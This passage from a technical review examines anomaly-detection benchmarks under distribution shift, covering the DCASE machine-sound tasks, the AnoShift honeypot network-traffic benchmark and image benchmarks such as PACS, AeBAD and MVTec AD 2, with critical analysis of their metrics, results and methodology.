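The two columns use different measures, so the drop within a row is not exact. Even so, the order is reversed, and the systems with the highest development scores here did worse than chance on the new machines. They may have overfitted to the labelled development anomalies, or the development scores may contain errors. Teams seem to have entered these scores themselves, since some are impossible, including a partial AUROC of 2,550%. In either case, the results on the new machines are more trustworthy.

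DCASE lists only the system with the best test score from each team, so the listed scores are slightly optimistic, particularly for teams that submitted several systems.

### A second microphone in 2026

Clean recordings are not always possible, because some factories cannot stop their machines. Nishida, Harada and colleagues therefore provided simultaneous recordings from two microphones, one near the machine and one farther away (*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, 2026). The distant microphone picks up less of the machine and relatively more noise, so a detector can use its recording to identify the noise in the nearer one. The other rules stayed the same, and the final test used five new machine types.

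A team from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories won with 70.24%. The next team scored 65.46% and the baseline 59.80%, according to DCASE. Of the 52 teams, 28 beat the baseline. The winner's margin over the baseline was twice as large as in 2025, but the two years are hard to compare because the machines changed.

Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system in *Anomalous Sound Detection Meets Noise-Aware Self-Supervised Learning*. It builds on BEATs, a network that had learned general audio features without labels, and works in four steps:

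1. The team simulated rooms with two microphones, using everyday sounds and noise from public collections.
2. It trained added layers to combine both noisy recordings and reproduce the features that BEATs gives for the clean sound. No clean machine sounds were necessary.
3. It adjusted the network to the machine recordings by having it classify machine type, domain and operating conditions.
4. To score a test clip, the system measures how far its features are from those of normal training clips.

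On the development machines, the added layers raised the average score of the adjusted network from 61.8% to 64.3%. Much of the gain came from valves, where the score rose from 80.6% to 95.6%, while the score for one of the two toy car data sets fell slightly. The organisers had simulated the valve recordings from measured room acoustics, which could favour a system trained on simulated rooms. But all recordings in the final test were real, and the system won there by a wide margin. The published results do not separate the source and target domains, so it is unclear whether the method helps with domain shift in particular or just reduces noise in both domains.

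### The same detector on several editions

Progress is hard to measure from one year to the next because the teams, machines and baselines change. Saengthong and Shinozaki partly address this by running the same methods on the data from 2020 and from 2022 to 2025. Their detectors, which need no training on machine sounds, extract features with a pretrained audio network and compare those of each test clip with those of the normal clips.

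Systems usually score a test clip by its distance from the most similar normal training clip. A normal clip can get a high anomaly score if it combines a machine sound from one training clip with background noise from another, because no single training clip matches both. Saengthong and Shinozaki instead split the features into frequency bands, find the nearest match for each band separately and average the distances. The winning system of 2026 also used this technique.

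The table gives percentage scores on the final test data for features from the EAT-large network. The second method also combines two ways of summarising each clip over time.

| Edition | Whole-clip matching | Matching by frequency band | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (no shift) | 78.0 | 86.1 | 8.1 |
| 2022 | 59.1 | 63.4 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 6.4 |
| 2024 | 59.8 | 63.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 1.6 |

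Both methods scored much higher on the 2020 data. The absence of domain shift is probably one reason, but the machines were also different, and the 2020 score is an arithmetic mean of AUROC and partial AUROC, which gives higher values than a harmonic mean. Matching by frequency band gave the largest gain in the edition without a shift, so it seems to be a better detector in general. These results do not suggest that it reduces the loss caused by a shift.

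### IMAD-DS and other sensors

IMAD-DS is a benchmark with recordings from several kinds of sensor. Saengthong and Shinozaki mention it but did not test their methods on it because they work with single-channel sound. The 2025 edition of the challenge includes sound recorded under the same operating conditions as IMAD-DS. Data from several sensors could show whether a second kind of measurement helps a detector distinguish a fault from a change of speed or new background noise. To test this, a benchmark would have to score the same detector with and without the additional sensors, separately for each domain.

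## AnoShift: ten years of network traffic

Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *AnoShift* that existing shift benchmarks covered supervised learning and that they knew of none for unsupervised learning. They overlooked the 2021 DCASE sound task. Unlike that task, AnoShift uses network traffic that changed naturally over ten years. It also compares detectors on test data increasingly far in time from their training data.

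### Traffic sent to decoy computers

The data set, Kyoto-2006+, comes from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University. A honeypot is a decoy computer with known weaknesses, set up to attract attackers and record what they do. It has no ordinary users and does not request connections, so researchers treat almost all traffic to it as malicious. A server that handles mail and DNS requests for a single internet domain was added to supply normal traffic, and all of its traffic is labelled normal. (DNS translates names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses.)

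AnoShift uses the version of the data that Tada, Kobayashi and colleagues described in *Generating Kyoto 2016 Dataset for NIDS evaluation* (2017). It covers November 2006 to December 2015 and contains 806 million sessions, each a single exchange between two computers. About 80% are labelled as attacks, although Dragoi and colleagues give 89.5%. Tada and colleagues extracted the sessions from all ten years with the same software version, so updates to the software cannot explain the changes over time.

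An intrusion detection system, an antivirus program and a detector of malicious code also checked the traffic. Together they raised alerts on at most 28 million of the 645 million attack sessions, or about 4%. Most attack sessions therefore got their label because of their source or destination rather than an alert. The university replaced its intrusion detection system around the end of 2009, and the system was out of service for several months. This probably had little effect on the labels, because so few of them depend on the system's alerts.

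Some of the labels are wrong. Tada and colleagues found that about 70 million attack sessions came from Kyoto University's own addresses and were not malicious. They attribute most of the supposed attacks from Japan to badly configured network equipment. These 70 million sessions make up 11% of all attack sessions. If a share m of the attack sessions looks exactly like normal traffic, a detector that ranks everything else perfectly has an AUROC of 1 − m/2. For m = 0.11, the AUROC is about 95%, and even if half of the attack labels were wrong, it would be 75%. Such errors lower the best possible score, but they would not push a good detector below 50%.

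The narrow range of normal traffic is a more serious limitation, which Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge. A detector trained on these data learns what is normal for a small mail and DNS server. An office network with thousands of users has much more varied normal traffic, so a low rate of false alarms on AnoShift would be weak evidence of a low rate there.

### Training years and test years

Each session has 14 features, including its duration, the type of service, the number of bytes sent and the share of recent connections that had errors. Detectors train on normal sessions from 2006 to 2010. There are three test sets:

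- IID (independent and identically distributed) contains held-back sessions from 2006 to 2010 and provides the in-distribution score.
- NEAR contains sessions from 2011 to 2013.
- FAR contains sessions from 2014 and 2015.

Dragoi and colleagues took 25,000 normal sessions from each month of the training, NEAR and FAR data, and 2,500 from each month of the IID data. They then added enough attack sessions to the test data to keep each year's original ratio of normal sessions to attacks.

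AnoShift calculates AUROC separately for each year and averages it over the years in a test set. A detector therefore only has to rank attacks above normal sessions from the same year. As in the 2021 DCASE rules, the score does not measure whether one alarm threshold would work in every period.

With this way of scoring, a value below 50% on AnoShift means that normal sessions tended to score higher than attacks from the same year. In DCASE since 2022, such a value can come partly from normal clips in the target domain scoring higher than anomalies in the source domain.

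### Evidence that the traffic changed

Dragoi and colleagues first compared the years one feature at a time. If a feature takes value k in a share p_k of sessions in one year and q_k in another, the Jeffreys divergence between the two years is

J(p, q) = Σ (p_k − q_k) · ln(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, the share of DNS traffic rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. If the feature only distinguishes DNS from everything else, the divergence is 0.33 · ln(0.37/0.04) + (−0.33) · ln(0.63/0.96), or about 0.87. A rise from 4% to 5% would give only 0.002.

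The type of service and the number of bytes sent by the source differed greatly between 2014–2015 and the other years. Dragoi and colleagues looked for such differences after seeing detectors fail on those two years, so this is a post hoc explanation. The method also misses changes in how features combine. For example, two years could have the same share of DNS sessions and the same share of long sessions, even if the DNS sessions were the long ones in only one of those years.

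They therefore also used an optimal-transport distance, which compares all features together. It measures roughly how far the sessions of one year would have to move, at minimum, to match those of another. They calculated it three times with 5,000 random sessions from each year. Normal sessions generally moved further from the training years as time passed, but the attacks of 2014 and 2015 were quite close to the normal sessions of the training years. A detector that flags unfamiliar traffic could therefore be expected to do badly on FAR, by flagging normal sessions and missing attacks.

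### Results in the three periods

The table gives AUROC in percent for eight of the eleven unsupervised detectors and for one supervised classifier. COPOD and ECOD give high scores to sessions whose feature values lie far in the tails of the data's distribution. The masked language model treats a session as a sentence of 14 words, hides some of the words at random, and gives the session a higher score if it assigned the hidden words a low probability. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and, unlike the others, learned from labelled attacks.

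| Detector | IID | NEAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.67 | 87.00 | 34.53 |
| Local outlier factor | 91.50 | 79.29 | 34.96 |
| Isolation forest | 86.09 | 75.26 | 27.16 |
| COPOD | 85.62 | 54.24 | 50.42 |
| ECOD | 84.76 | 44.87 | 49.19 |
| Masked language model (BERT) | 84.54 | 86.05 | 28.15 |
| Autoencoder | 81.00 | 44.06 | 19.96 |
| One-class SVM | 76.86 | 71.43 | 49.57 |
| XGBoost (supervised) | 99.79 | 98.63 | 38.66 |

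COPOD has the best FAR score of the eleven unsupervised detectors, but at 50.42% it is no better than random scoring. Deep SVDD, the best detector on IID and NEAR, gives a normal session a higher anomaly score than an attack in about 65% of pairs on FAR.

A lack of labelled attacks in training cannot explain XGBoost's failure on FAR. What it learned from the attacks of 2006 to 2010 still worked almost perfectly in 2011 to 2013, but on FAR its ranking of attacks and normal traffic reversed. Two other supervised models, both neural networks, also did very well on IID and NEAR but fell below 40% on FAR. The best supervised model on FAR was a support vector machine, at 55.92%.

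### What the 2014 and 2015 data test

If later attacks look like earlier normal traffic, then P(y | x) has changed, because the same features now have a different label. This is concept shift, like swapping cat and dog labels, which no method could detect from the inputs alone. A detector trained only on data up to 2010 cannot infer that traffic that was normal then has since become typical of attacks. FAR therefore tests something different from a DCASE recording of a healthy motor at a new speed, which a good detector might still classify as healthy.

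The reversal has at least two explanations. *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to attackers who imitate normal traffic to get past firewalls. Attackers do this in practice, but the normal traffic here comes from one research server, and most attackers had no reason to imitate it.

The rise in DNS traffic is a simpler explanation, which Dragoi and colleagues name as a possible root cause. The server that produced the normal sessions provided DNS, so a detector could have learned early on that DNS sessions are normal. According to Tada and colleagues, DNS services also ran inside the honeypots, and the alerts included attempted DNS amplification attacks. The attacker sends small requests with a forged return address, so that the much larger replies flood the victim. Such requests could look a lot like ordinary DNS traffic. Removing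 all DNS sessions from the test data and scoring the detectors again would show how much of the reversal those sessions cause.

A single event may also have had a large influence. On 27 March 2015, one address sent 17.6 million sessions to the honeypots in about three hours. Tada and colleagues report around 10 million attack sessions in a typical month of that period, so this burst made up roughly an eighth of the year's attacks. FAR covers only two years, much as a medical benchmark might have only two test hospitals, so its results may reflect the peculiarities of those years more than the passage of time.

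Dragoi and colleagues also published a control in their code repository. They trained the same detectors on normal sessions from all ten years and tested them on held-out data from all ten. Deep SVDD reached 88.24% and isolation forest 81.27%. If the first figure is an average over years, and Deep SVDD scored as well on 2006 to 2013 as it had on IID, it scored about 70% on the last two years. A model that has seen recent normal traffic can therefore probably detect the later attacks. The control resembles the comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend for WILDS, in which one model also trains on target data. A score for each year would make it more precise.

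### A gradual decline or a single break?

The masked language model's scores for individual years suggest a sudden break, although Dragoi and colleagues describe performance as getting steadily worse with distance in time. On the full data, the model's AUROC stayed between 82% and 91% every year from 2006 to 2013, and was highest in 2011 and 2012. It then fell from 86.74% in 2013 to 24.05% in 2014, and rose to 38.84% in 2015.

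The decline of some other detectors between IID and NEAR depends heavily on how Dragoi and colleagues prepared the data. A masked language model needs a limited vocabulary, so they sorted three features (duration, bytes sent and bytes received) into 233 bins, each about 10% wider than the one before. They used these bins for all detectors to keep the comparison fair. They also tested five detectors with the original numbers:

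| Detector | IID, NEAR, FAR with binning | IID, NEAR, FAR without binning |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 86.09, 75.26, 27.16 | 94.41, 95.13, 32.81 |
| Autoencoder | 81.00, 44.06, 19.96 | 89.59, 86.76, 30.79 |
| One-class SVM | 76.86, 71.43, 49.57 | 81.87, 71.24, 50.95 |
| COPOD | 85.62, 54.24, 50.42 | 79.03, 65.67, 60.12 |
| ECOD | 84.76, 44.87, 49.19 | 79.38, 69.80, 60.84 |

Without binning, isolation forest did slightly better on NEAR than on IID, whereas in the main results it dropped by almost 11 points. The autoencoder's drop shrank from 37 points to 3, but the one-class SVM's grew from about 5 points to 11. Dragoi and colleagues write that the results without binning follow the same downward trend, but this is true of isolation forest only between NEAR and FAR.

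The low scores on FAR are more robust. Isolation forest and the autoencoder stayed far below 50% with either version of the features. But COPOD and ECOD rose to about 60% without binning, so some information that separates attacks from normal sessions on FAR survived the shift and was lost in the binning. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that binning made more of the values on FAR rare, which would make normal sessions there look more unusual.

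### Prevalence and the fall in PR-AUC

Dragoi and colleagues also report PR-AUC separately for normal sessions and attacks. The scores for normal sessions fall quickly, which they take to mean that normal traffic was changing continuously. But the share of normal sessions also fell, and PR-AUC depends on that share.

Detectors with an AUROC near 50% give a rough estimate of the share of normal sessions, because the PR-AUC of random scores for a class is about equal to that class's share of the data. On FAR, four detectors have an AUROC between 49% and 51%. PR-AUC for normal sessions is 14% to 15% for three of them and 11% for the fourth, whose results varied more between runs, so probably about one session in seven is normal. The same reasoning suggests roughly a quarter on NEAR. On IID, most detectors have a similar PR-AUC for both classes, so the classes are probably close to balanced.

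The results of the masked language model show how this change in proportions affects PR-AUC:

| Measure (%) | IID | NEAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84.54 | 86.05 | 28.15 |
| PR-AUC for normal sessions | 74.61 | 58.94 | 8.22 |
| PR-AUC for attacks | 89.83 | 95.96 | 78.38 |

From IID to NEAR, PR-AUC for normal sessions fell by almost 16 points while AUROC rose slightly. A smaller share of normal sessions in NEAR would produce this combination and the higher PR-AUC for attacks. On FAR, the PR-AUC of 78.38% for attacks is below the chance level of about 86%. A change in the share of normal sessions cannot explain the collapse in AUROC on FAR, because AUROC does not depend on that share.

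### Training on one year after another

Dragoi and colleagues then tested whether a different training procedure could make the masked language model more robust. They trained it in three ways on normal sessions from 2006 to 2010:

- In ordinary training, they mixed the sessions from all available years and trained a new model on them.
- In fine-tuning, they trained a model on 2006 and then continued training it on each later year in turn.
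- In distillation, they trained a new model, the student, for each later year. The student had to predict hidden features and also to imitate the predictions of the previous year's model, the teacher. It then became the teacher for the next year.

The table shows AUROC in percent for the models trained up to 2010, together with an ordinary model trained only up to 2007.

| Test year | Ordinary, up to 2007 | Ordinary, up to 2010 | Fine-tuned, up to 2010 | Distilled, up to 2010 |
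|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 88.95 | 89.92 | 89.92 | 90.32 |
| 2012 | 95.85 | 86.63 | 89.14 | 91.51 |
| 2013 | 94.05 | 81.87 | 84.06 | 86.04 |
| 2014 | 28.56 | 21.16 | 20.57 | 23.13 |
| 2015 | 49.01 | 34.07 | 30.04 | 39.69 |
| Average | 71.3 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 66.1 |

Among the models trained on data up to 2010, distillation performed best in every test year, with an average gain of 3.4 points. Dragoi and colleagues conclude that training that accounts for the shift leads to better detectors.

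The first column of results makes this conclusion doubtful. An ordinary model that had seen only 2006 and 2007 averaged 71.3%, more than the distilled model that had seen three additional years. The additional data were closer in time to the test years, so under a gradual shift they should have helped, but they did so only for 2011, by one point. The distilled model also did better without them, averaging 75.4% when training stopped at 2007. Distillation may have helped mainly by keeping the model close to its earliest version, which happened to work better on the later data. Comparing the distilled model with an ordinary one trained only on the oldest data would test this.

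Another reason the gains on 2014 and 2015 are hard to interpret is that an AUROC below 50% rises if the detector's scores become less informative. If a coin toss decided 35% of the comparisons between an attack and a normal session, the ordinary model's AUROC on 2015 would rise from 34.07% to about 39.7%, matching the distilled model's. An improvement from 21% to 23% may likewise mean that the model makes the same mistake slightly less consistently. The gains of 4.9 points on 2012 and 4.2 points on 2013 are better evidence for distillation, because those scores are well above 50%.

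### Zero-shot detection by batch normalisation

Among methods that do not learn from labelled attacks, the first to score clearly above 50% on FAR with the binned features does so by looking at several test sessions at once. Li and colleagues call it zero-shot because it requires no training on data from the new period. It relies on batch normalisation, a common step in neural networks that subtracts the average of the current batch from each feature and divides by the standard deviation. In its simplest form, without a network, the anomaly score of sample i in batch B is

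S_i = Σ ((x_i − μ_B) / σ_B)²

where the sum runs over the features, and μ_B and σ_B are the mean and standard deviation of a feature in that batch.

Suppose a batch has one feature with values 4, 5, 5, 6 and 15. The mean is 7, and the scores are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.9, so the last sample stands out. If a shift adds 100 to every value, the mean also rises by 100 and the scores stay the same. The method tolerates changes that affect the whole batch, but it needs most of the batch to be normal. If the values are 4, 15, 15, 15 and 16, and only the 4 is normal, the normal sample gets the highest score.

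Li and colleagues apply this normalisation in several layers of a network, so that it acts on both the original and the learned features. For AnoShift, they treated each training year as a separate task. In each training batch, 80% of the sessions came from one task and 20% from others, and the network learned to give high scores to the 20%. They created more tasks by reordering the features. This training teaches the network to score each session relative to the rest of its batch instead of against a fixed idea of normal traffic.

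Two versions of the method, based on different detectors, reached 62.0% and 62.5% on FAR when 1% of the test sessions were attacks. With 20% attacks, they scored 59.1% and 62.0%. All ten detectors that Li and colleagues compared with it scored below 50% on FAR.

However, these results come from a modified test. About 86% of sessions in the original FAR data are attacks, which would make the method's main assumption false, so Li and colleagues reduced the share to between 1% and 20%. This range is more realistic for most networks. The change should hardly affect AUROC for a detector that scores each session separately, but it determines whether a method that compares sessions within a batch can work at all.

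The method also receives more information than ordinary detectors, because at test time it is given a batch of unlabelled sessions from the new period and can rely on most of them being normal. It should therefore be compared with other methods that adapt to test data. By this standard the gain is modest, since COPOD and ECOD reached 60.12% and 60.84% on the original FAR data without binning. Li and colleagues did not include those two in their comparison, and describe them as methods that also have to model the whole test set.

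The method seems to have traded performance on earlier years for its gain on FAR. Over 2011 to 2015, one version averaged 74.0% with 1% attacks, against 70.8% for a nearest-neighbour detector. If each year counts equally, the method scored about 82% on 2011 to 2013 and the nearest-neighbour detector about 88%. A detector that drops its fixed model of normal traffic loses useful information in years when that model is still accurate.

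### Results from 2025 and 2026

Little progress on FAR has appeared since then. In June 2026, the leaderboard site OpenCodePapers still listed 62.5% as the best score, and its newest AnoShift entry dated from February 2023. The list can easily miss results that nobody submitted. It also ranks the zero-shot method alongside the original detectors, despite the different mix of attacks and the additional information.

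Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, used AnoShift to test a supervised model that adapts to new traffic. They trained it on data from 2007, adapted it with data from 2011 and tested it on data from 2011 to 2014. The model assigns its own labels to the new sessions when it adapts, so nobody has to label them by hand. Across three data sets, its F1 was up to 11.72% higher than that of an earlier method. These scores cannot be compared with the AUROC scores above, because the model learned from labelled attacks and adapted to later traffic. F1 also depends on prevalence. If 86% of sessions are attacks, a program that labels everything as an attack has an F1 of about 92%. Mousavipour and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which would be 50% for such a program.

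Mousavipour and colleagues added two other data sets, partly because Kyoto-2006+'s creators had not explained its shifts. The later one, from 2019, contained so few normal sessions that Mousavipour and colleagues generated more, and 98% of the normal sessions they used were synthetic.

*When Normality Shifts* (2026) avoids the problem of unexplained changes by creating the shift itself. It takes 15 tabular data sets, groups the normal samples in each by similarity and arranges the groups so that the test set also contains normal samples unlike those in training. It then confirms the difference with the two measures that Dragoi and colleagues used, Jeffreys divergence and optimal-transport distance. Researchers therefore know that the new samples are normal and why they differ from the training data. But differences between groups within one data set may not resemble the changes in a network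 over several years.

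## Image benchmarks: added corruptions, changed styles and real changes in lighting

Researchers can choose what changes in an image benchmark, whereas nobody designed the changes in AnoShift's network traffic, and their causes remain uncertain. Researchers can add noise or blur to existing pictures, switch to another style such as sketches, or photograph objects again under new conditions. The first two options take little effort, and the third comes closest to what a factory camera records.

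### Corruptions and changes of style

Cao and colleagues built a benchmark from four existing image collections. One is MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of industrial object and material. Detectors train on 3,629 normal images, and some of the 1,725 test images show real defects. Another is CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures from ten categories. They created shifted versions of both test sets by changing the brightness or contrast, blurring the images or adding noise. They applied these changes at severity level 3 out of 5 for MVTec AD and level 5 for CIFAR-10.

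The other two collections change the style of the images. Detectors trained on the grey handwritten digits of MNIST are tested on MNIST-M, where random coloured patches lie over the digits. On PACS, which also appears in DomainBed, detectors are trained on photographs and tested on art, cartoons and sketches. Training never includes shifted images.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the categories in each collection. GNL is a method that Cao and colleagues developed themselves.

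| Test images | Reverse distillation | GNL |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, unchanged | 98.64 | 97.99 |
| MVTec AD, brightness | 96.50 | 97.43 |
| MVTec AD, contrast | 94.12 | 97.46 |
| MVTec AD, blur | 98.9 | 97.77 |
| MVTec AD, noise | 90.14 | 94.10 |
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 84.62 | 82.29 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 75.89 | 77.94 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 65.34 | 66.13 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 66.67 | 64.04 |
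| CIFAR-10, noise | 58.82 | 61.51 |
| MNIST | 98.89 | 96.91 |
| MNIST-M | 58.09 | 70.87 |
| PACS, photographs | 81.49 | 87.67 |
| PACS, art | 61.07 | 65.62 |
| PACS, cartoons | 60.34 | 67.96 |
| PACS, sketches | 55.06 | 62.39 |

Reverse distillation, one of the best earlier detectors, lost at most 8.5 points on MVTec AD. On MNIST-M it fell from almost perfect to 58.09%, and on sketches it was close to the 50% that random scores would give. The drop varied widely between categories, which the averages don't show. With added noise, its score stayed at 100% for leather but fell from about 98% to 55% for zippers.

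Noise may cause part of such a loss by hiding small defects, but the benchmark can't measure how much because it has no control detector trained on noisy images.

The results for each style appear to be computed only from images of that style. If so, a detector is not penalised for giving every sketch a higher anomaly score than every photograph, and the low results mean that it can barely tell normal sketches from anomalous ones. It could do even worse with one threshold for both styles, as in DCASE.

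### One category against the rest

MVTec AD has real defects, but the other three collections contain only ordinary categories. Cao and colleagues therefore treat one category as normal, for example elephants, and train a detector only on photographs of elephants. In the test, dogs, guitars and all other categories count as anomalies. They repeat this for each category and average the results. For the digits, they also tried a version in which even numbers are normal and odd numbers are anomalous. In that version, reverse distillation fell from 88.70% on MNIST to 51.74% on MNIST-M.

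Detecting a dog among elephants is a poor substitute for detecting a factory defect, because a dog differs from an elephant across the whole picture, while a scratched metal nut differs from other nuts in only one small place. The normal images also vary much more, since elephants appear in many poses and surroundings, while a factory camera usually photographs the same part from the same angle. The conversion is closer to tasks such as noticing an unexpected species in wildlife photographs.

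The change of style makes the task ambiguous, because nothing in the training images indicates whether shape or texture should count. A sketched elephant shares the shape of the training images but not their texture, while a photographed dog shares only their texture.

Results for single categories suggest that the detectors often respond to something other than the category. With elephants as the normal category, KDAD, another detector with a teacher and a student network, scored 91.78% on photographs but 15.53% on sketches, so it ranked most sketched elephants as more anomalous than other sketched objects. With guitars as the normal category, f-AnoGAN, which tries to rebuild images with a generative network, scored 42.82% on photographs but 96.94% on sketches. Its score on photographs was worse than chance, so it is unlikely to have learned to recognise guitars from them. Sketched guitars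 may be easier to rebuild than other sketches.

### Why generalisation methods added little

Many domain-generalisation methods need class labels or several training domains, which a detector trained on one normal category does not have. Cao and colleagues chose four that need neither and added them to reverse distillation. AugMix trains on blends of distorted versions of an image. MixStyle and EFDM mix the style of different training images inside the network, and Jigsaw trains the network to reassemble shuffled pieces of an image.

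On MNIST-M, the best of these combinations reached 59.61%, only 1.5 points more than reverse distillation alone. None of them helped on art, and the best gained less than three points on cartoons. Jigsaw raised the score on sketches to 62.15% but scored 62.19% on photographs, about 19 points below reverse distillation alone.

Cao and colleagues attribute this to the uniformity of the training data. If all training images are photographs of elephants, mixing the styles of two of them produces another image that looks like a photograph, not a sketch. Some distortions also produce images that resemble anomalies, and a detector trained on these learns to treat them as normal. The explanation is plausible, but no separate experiment tests it. The comparison may also understate how well the methods can perform, because they were run with the training settings of reverse distillation.

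### How GNL works and what it gained

GNL, short for generalised normality learning, changes reverse distillation both in training and at test time. In training, it makes two distorted copies of each normal image with AugMix. It then penalises differences between the features of the original and those of the copies at two points in the network:

L = 0.9 · L_original + 0.05 · L_bottleneck + 0.05 · L_final

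L_original is the usual loss of reverse distillation. L_bottleneck compares the compressed features, which represent the content of the image, and L_final compares the rebuilt low-level features, such as edges and corners. A network that minimises this loss should represent an object the same way after a harmless change in appearance.

At test time, GNL picks a random normal training image and moves the test image's features towards that image's style. It sorts the feature values of both images and combines values of the same rank:

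new value = (1 − α) · test value + α · training value of the same rank

If the test image has the values 10, 30 and 20, the training image has 2, 4 and 6, and α is 0.5, the new values are 6, 18 and 12. They keep the relative order of the test values, which preserves the test image's pattern, but their range is closer to that of the training image. GNL does this in the first two blocks of the teacher network, where features mostly describe style.

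The largest gain in the table is 12.8 points, on MNIST-M. GNL gained between 4.6 and 7.6 points on the three shifted styles of PACS, where both parts of the method contributed. On sketches, for example, the training step alone reached 57.12%, the test-time step alone 57.04%, and both together 62.39%. GNL did worse than reverse distillation on blurred images and on three of the four unshifted test sets.

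Cao and colleagues write that GNL beats the other methods on all of the shifted PACS styles, but f-AnoGAN scored higher on sketches, averaging 63.77%. It scored above 93% on guitars, houses and people, but at most 52% on the four animals. A user could not rely on such a detector, and an average of 62% or 64% is little evidence of what a method has learned.

### GNL's settings and its training distortions

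The main settings of GNL are the weights in the loss and α, which controls how far the features move. Cao and colleagues do not describe a validation set for choosing them, and they compare different values on the PACS test domains. In DomainBed's terms, this would be test-domain selection.

For PACS, the effect is probably small. With four different sets of weights, the training step alone scored between 56.84% and 59.97% on sketches, and the set that GNL uses scored only 57.12%. The value of α used for PACS, 0.5, was not the best for sketches either. MNIST is more doubtful because Cao and colleagues set α to 0.9 there instead of 0.5 without explaining how they chose it, and the largest gain comes from that data set.

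A second problem is that GNL may have been trained on two of the four test corruptions, brightness and contrast, because AugMix can change both. When Cao and colleagues tested AugMix as a competing method on MVTec AD and CIFAR-10, they removed those two distortions to keep the test fair. For GNL, they mention removing only distortions that could create anomalies, such as shearing and shifting the image.

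The overlap in distortions would matter most for the experiment with stronger contrast changes on MVTec AD, where GNL still scored about 90% at the two highest severities while the competing methods lost 30 to 35 points. GNL's four-point gain under noise is more reliable evidence, because noise is not one of the overlapping distortions.

### AeBAD: engine blades under new conditions

Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025), in *Robust AD*, argue that synthetic changes often miss the complexity of real ones. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) makes synthetic changes more varied by applying one or two random transformations to each test image, such as blur, shadows or a different brightness. But a transformation of the finished picture has no information about the object's depth or material. Moving a real lamp changes the shadows and reflections, and can make a scratch more or less visible.

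AeBAD captures such changes on camera, in images of aero-engine blades. Its main part, AeBAD-S, has 521 normal training images taken under one set of conditions. The 1,639 test images fall into four groups: 689 taken under the training conditions, 305 with a new background, 273 with new lighting and 372 from a new viewpoint. Of the test images, 490 are normal and 1,149 show one of four kinds of damage.

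*NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on AeBAD-S and the original MVTec AD. The table shows AUROC in percent for seven of them. PatchCore stores features of small patches from normal images and measures how far a test image's patch features are from the stored ones. RAD also compares test images with stored normal images. Dinomaly and MMR learn to reconstruct normal features, and MMR was introduced with AeBAD. FiCo extends reverse distillation and targets the shifts in the benchmark of Cao, Zhu and Pang.

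| Detector | MVTec AD | AeBAD-S |
|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 99.7 | 80.3 |
| RAD | 99.6 | 74.8 |
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 68.5 |
| NFAD | 99.0 | 91.0 |
| Reverse distillation | 98.6 | 81.1 |
| MMR | 98.4 | 84.6 |
| FiCo | 97.7 | 75.7 |

These detectors are within two points of each other on MVTec AD but more than 22 points apart on AeBAD-S, where the ranking is also very different. FiCo, which was developed for added corruptions and changed styles, did worse on real changes than the plain reverse distillation it builds on. This suggests that good results on synthetic tests may not carry over to real changes. However, these figures come from the developers of a competing method.

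The difference between the two columns does not measure the effect of the shift, because the AeBAD-S score is the average over all four groups of test images, including the one without a shift. NFAD scored 90.6% under the training conditions, 95.6% with new backgrounds, 91.7% with new illumination and 86.0% from new viewpoints, so two of the shifted groups were easier for it than the unshifted one. For NFAD at least, the blades and their damage must be harder than the objects in MVTec AD even without any shift. Measuring how much the other detectors lose under each shift would require their scores for each group as well.

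### MVTec AD 2: the same scenes in different light

*From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025), an account of an industrial anomaly-detection challenge, calls the original MVTec AD almost perfectly solved. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with eight inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images. It includes transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects. According to *SuperAD* (2025), a paper on one of the challenge entries, each task has at least four lighting conditions: regular, too dark, too bright and with additional light sources.

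MVTec, the machine-vision company that publishes both data sets, supplies training and validation images without defects. The test data have three parts:

- A public part covers every lighting condition and marks the exact pixels of each defect.
- A private part contains images under regular lighting only.
- A private mixed part contains the same scenes as the private part under varied lighting.

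The two private parts show the same scenes, so a drop in score from one to the other cannot come from harder objects or smaller defects, as it could in AeBAD, but it can come from lighting that makes a defect harder to see. The labels for both private parts stay on MVTec's server, so researchers cannot tune a detector directly on them, but they can tune it on the public part, which has labelled defects under all the lighting conditions.

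The main measure, AU-PRO, scores how well a detector locates defects. At each threshold, it averages the share of each defect's area that the detector marks, so a small scratch counts as much as a large dent. AU-PRO is the area under the curve of this average against the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly marks (the false-positive rate). On MVTec AD 2, the curve stops at a false-positive rate of 5%.

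When the benchmark was released in 2025, the best methods that Heckler-Kram and colleagues tested scored below 60% on average. *SuperAD* reports that the AU-PRO of one detector, MSFlow, was 51.1% lower on the private mixed part than on the private part. This is presumably a relative change, since a loss of 51 points would leave a score near zero.

Losses can be much smaller for other detectors. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of one detector on the public part under each kind of lighting. Images that were too dark lowered AUROC by 2.6 and 4.0 points, while images that were too bright raised it by about one point. Under another change of lighting, the first version lost 5.1 points of AUROC and 4.3 points of AU-PRO, and the second lost 1.7 and 9.3. The second version was therefore more robust at detecting faulty products but less robust at locating the defects. These results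 come from a single training run, and the same name can stand for different lighting changes in different tasks.

### NFAD: removing the directions of harmless change

Nuisance-filtered anomaly detection (NFAD) is designed to learn which changes in an image's features are harmless. Like reverse distillation, it trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's features for normal images. The residual r is the difference between the student's and teacher's features at one place in the image, and a large residual suggests an anomaly.

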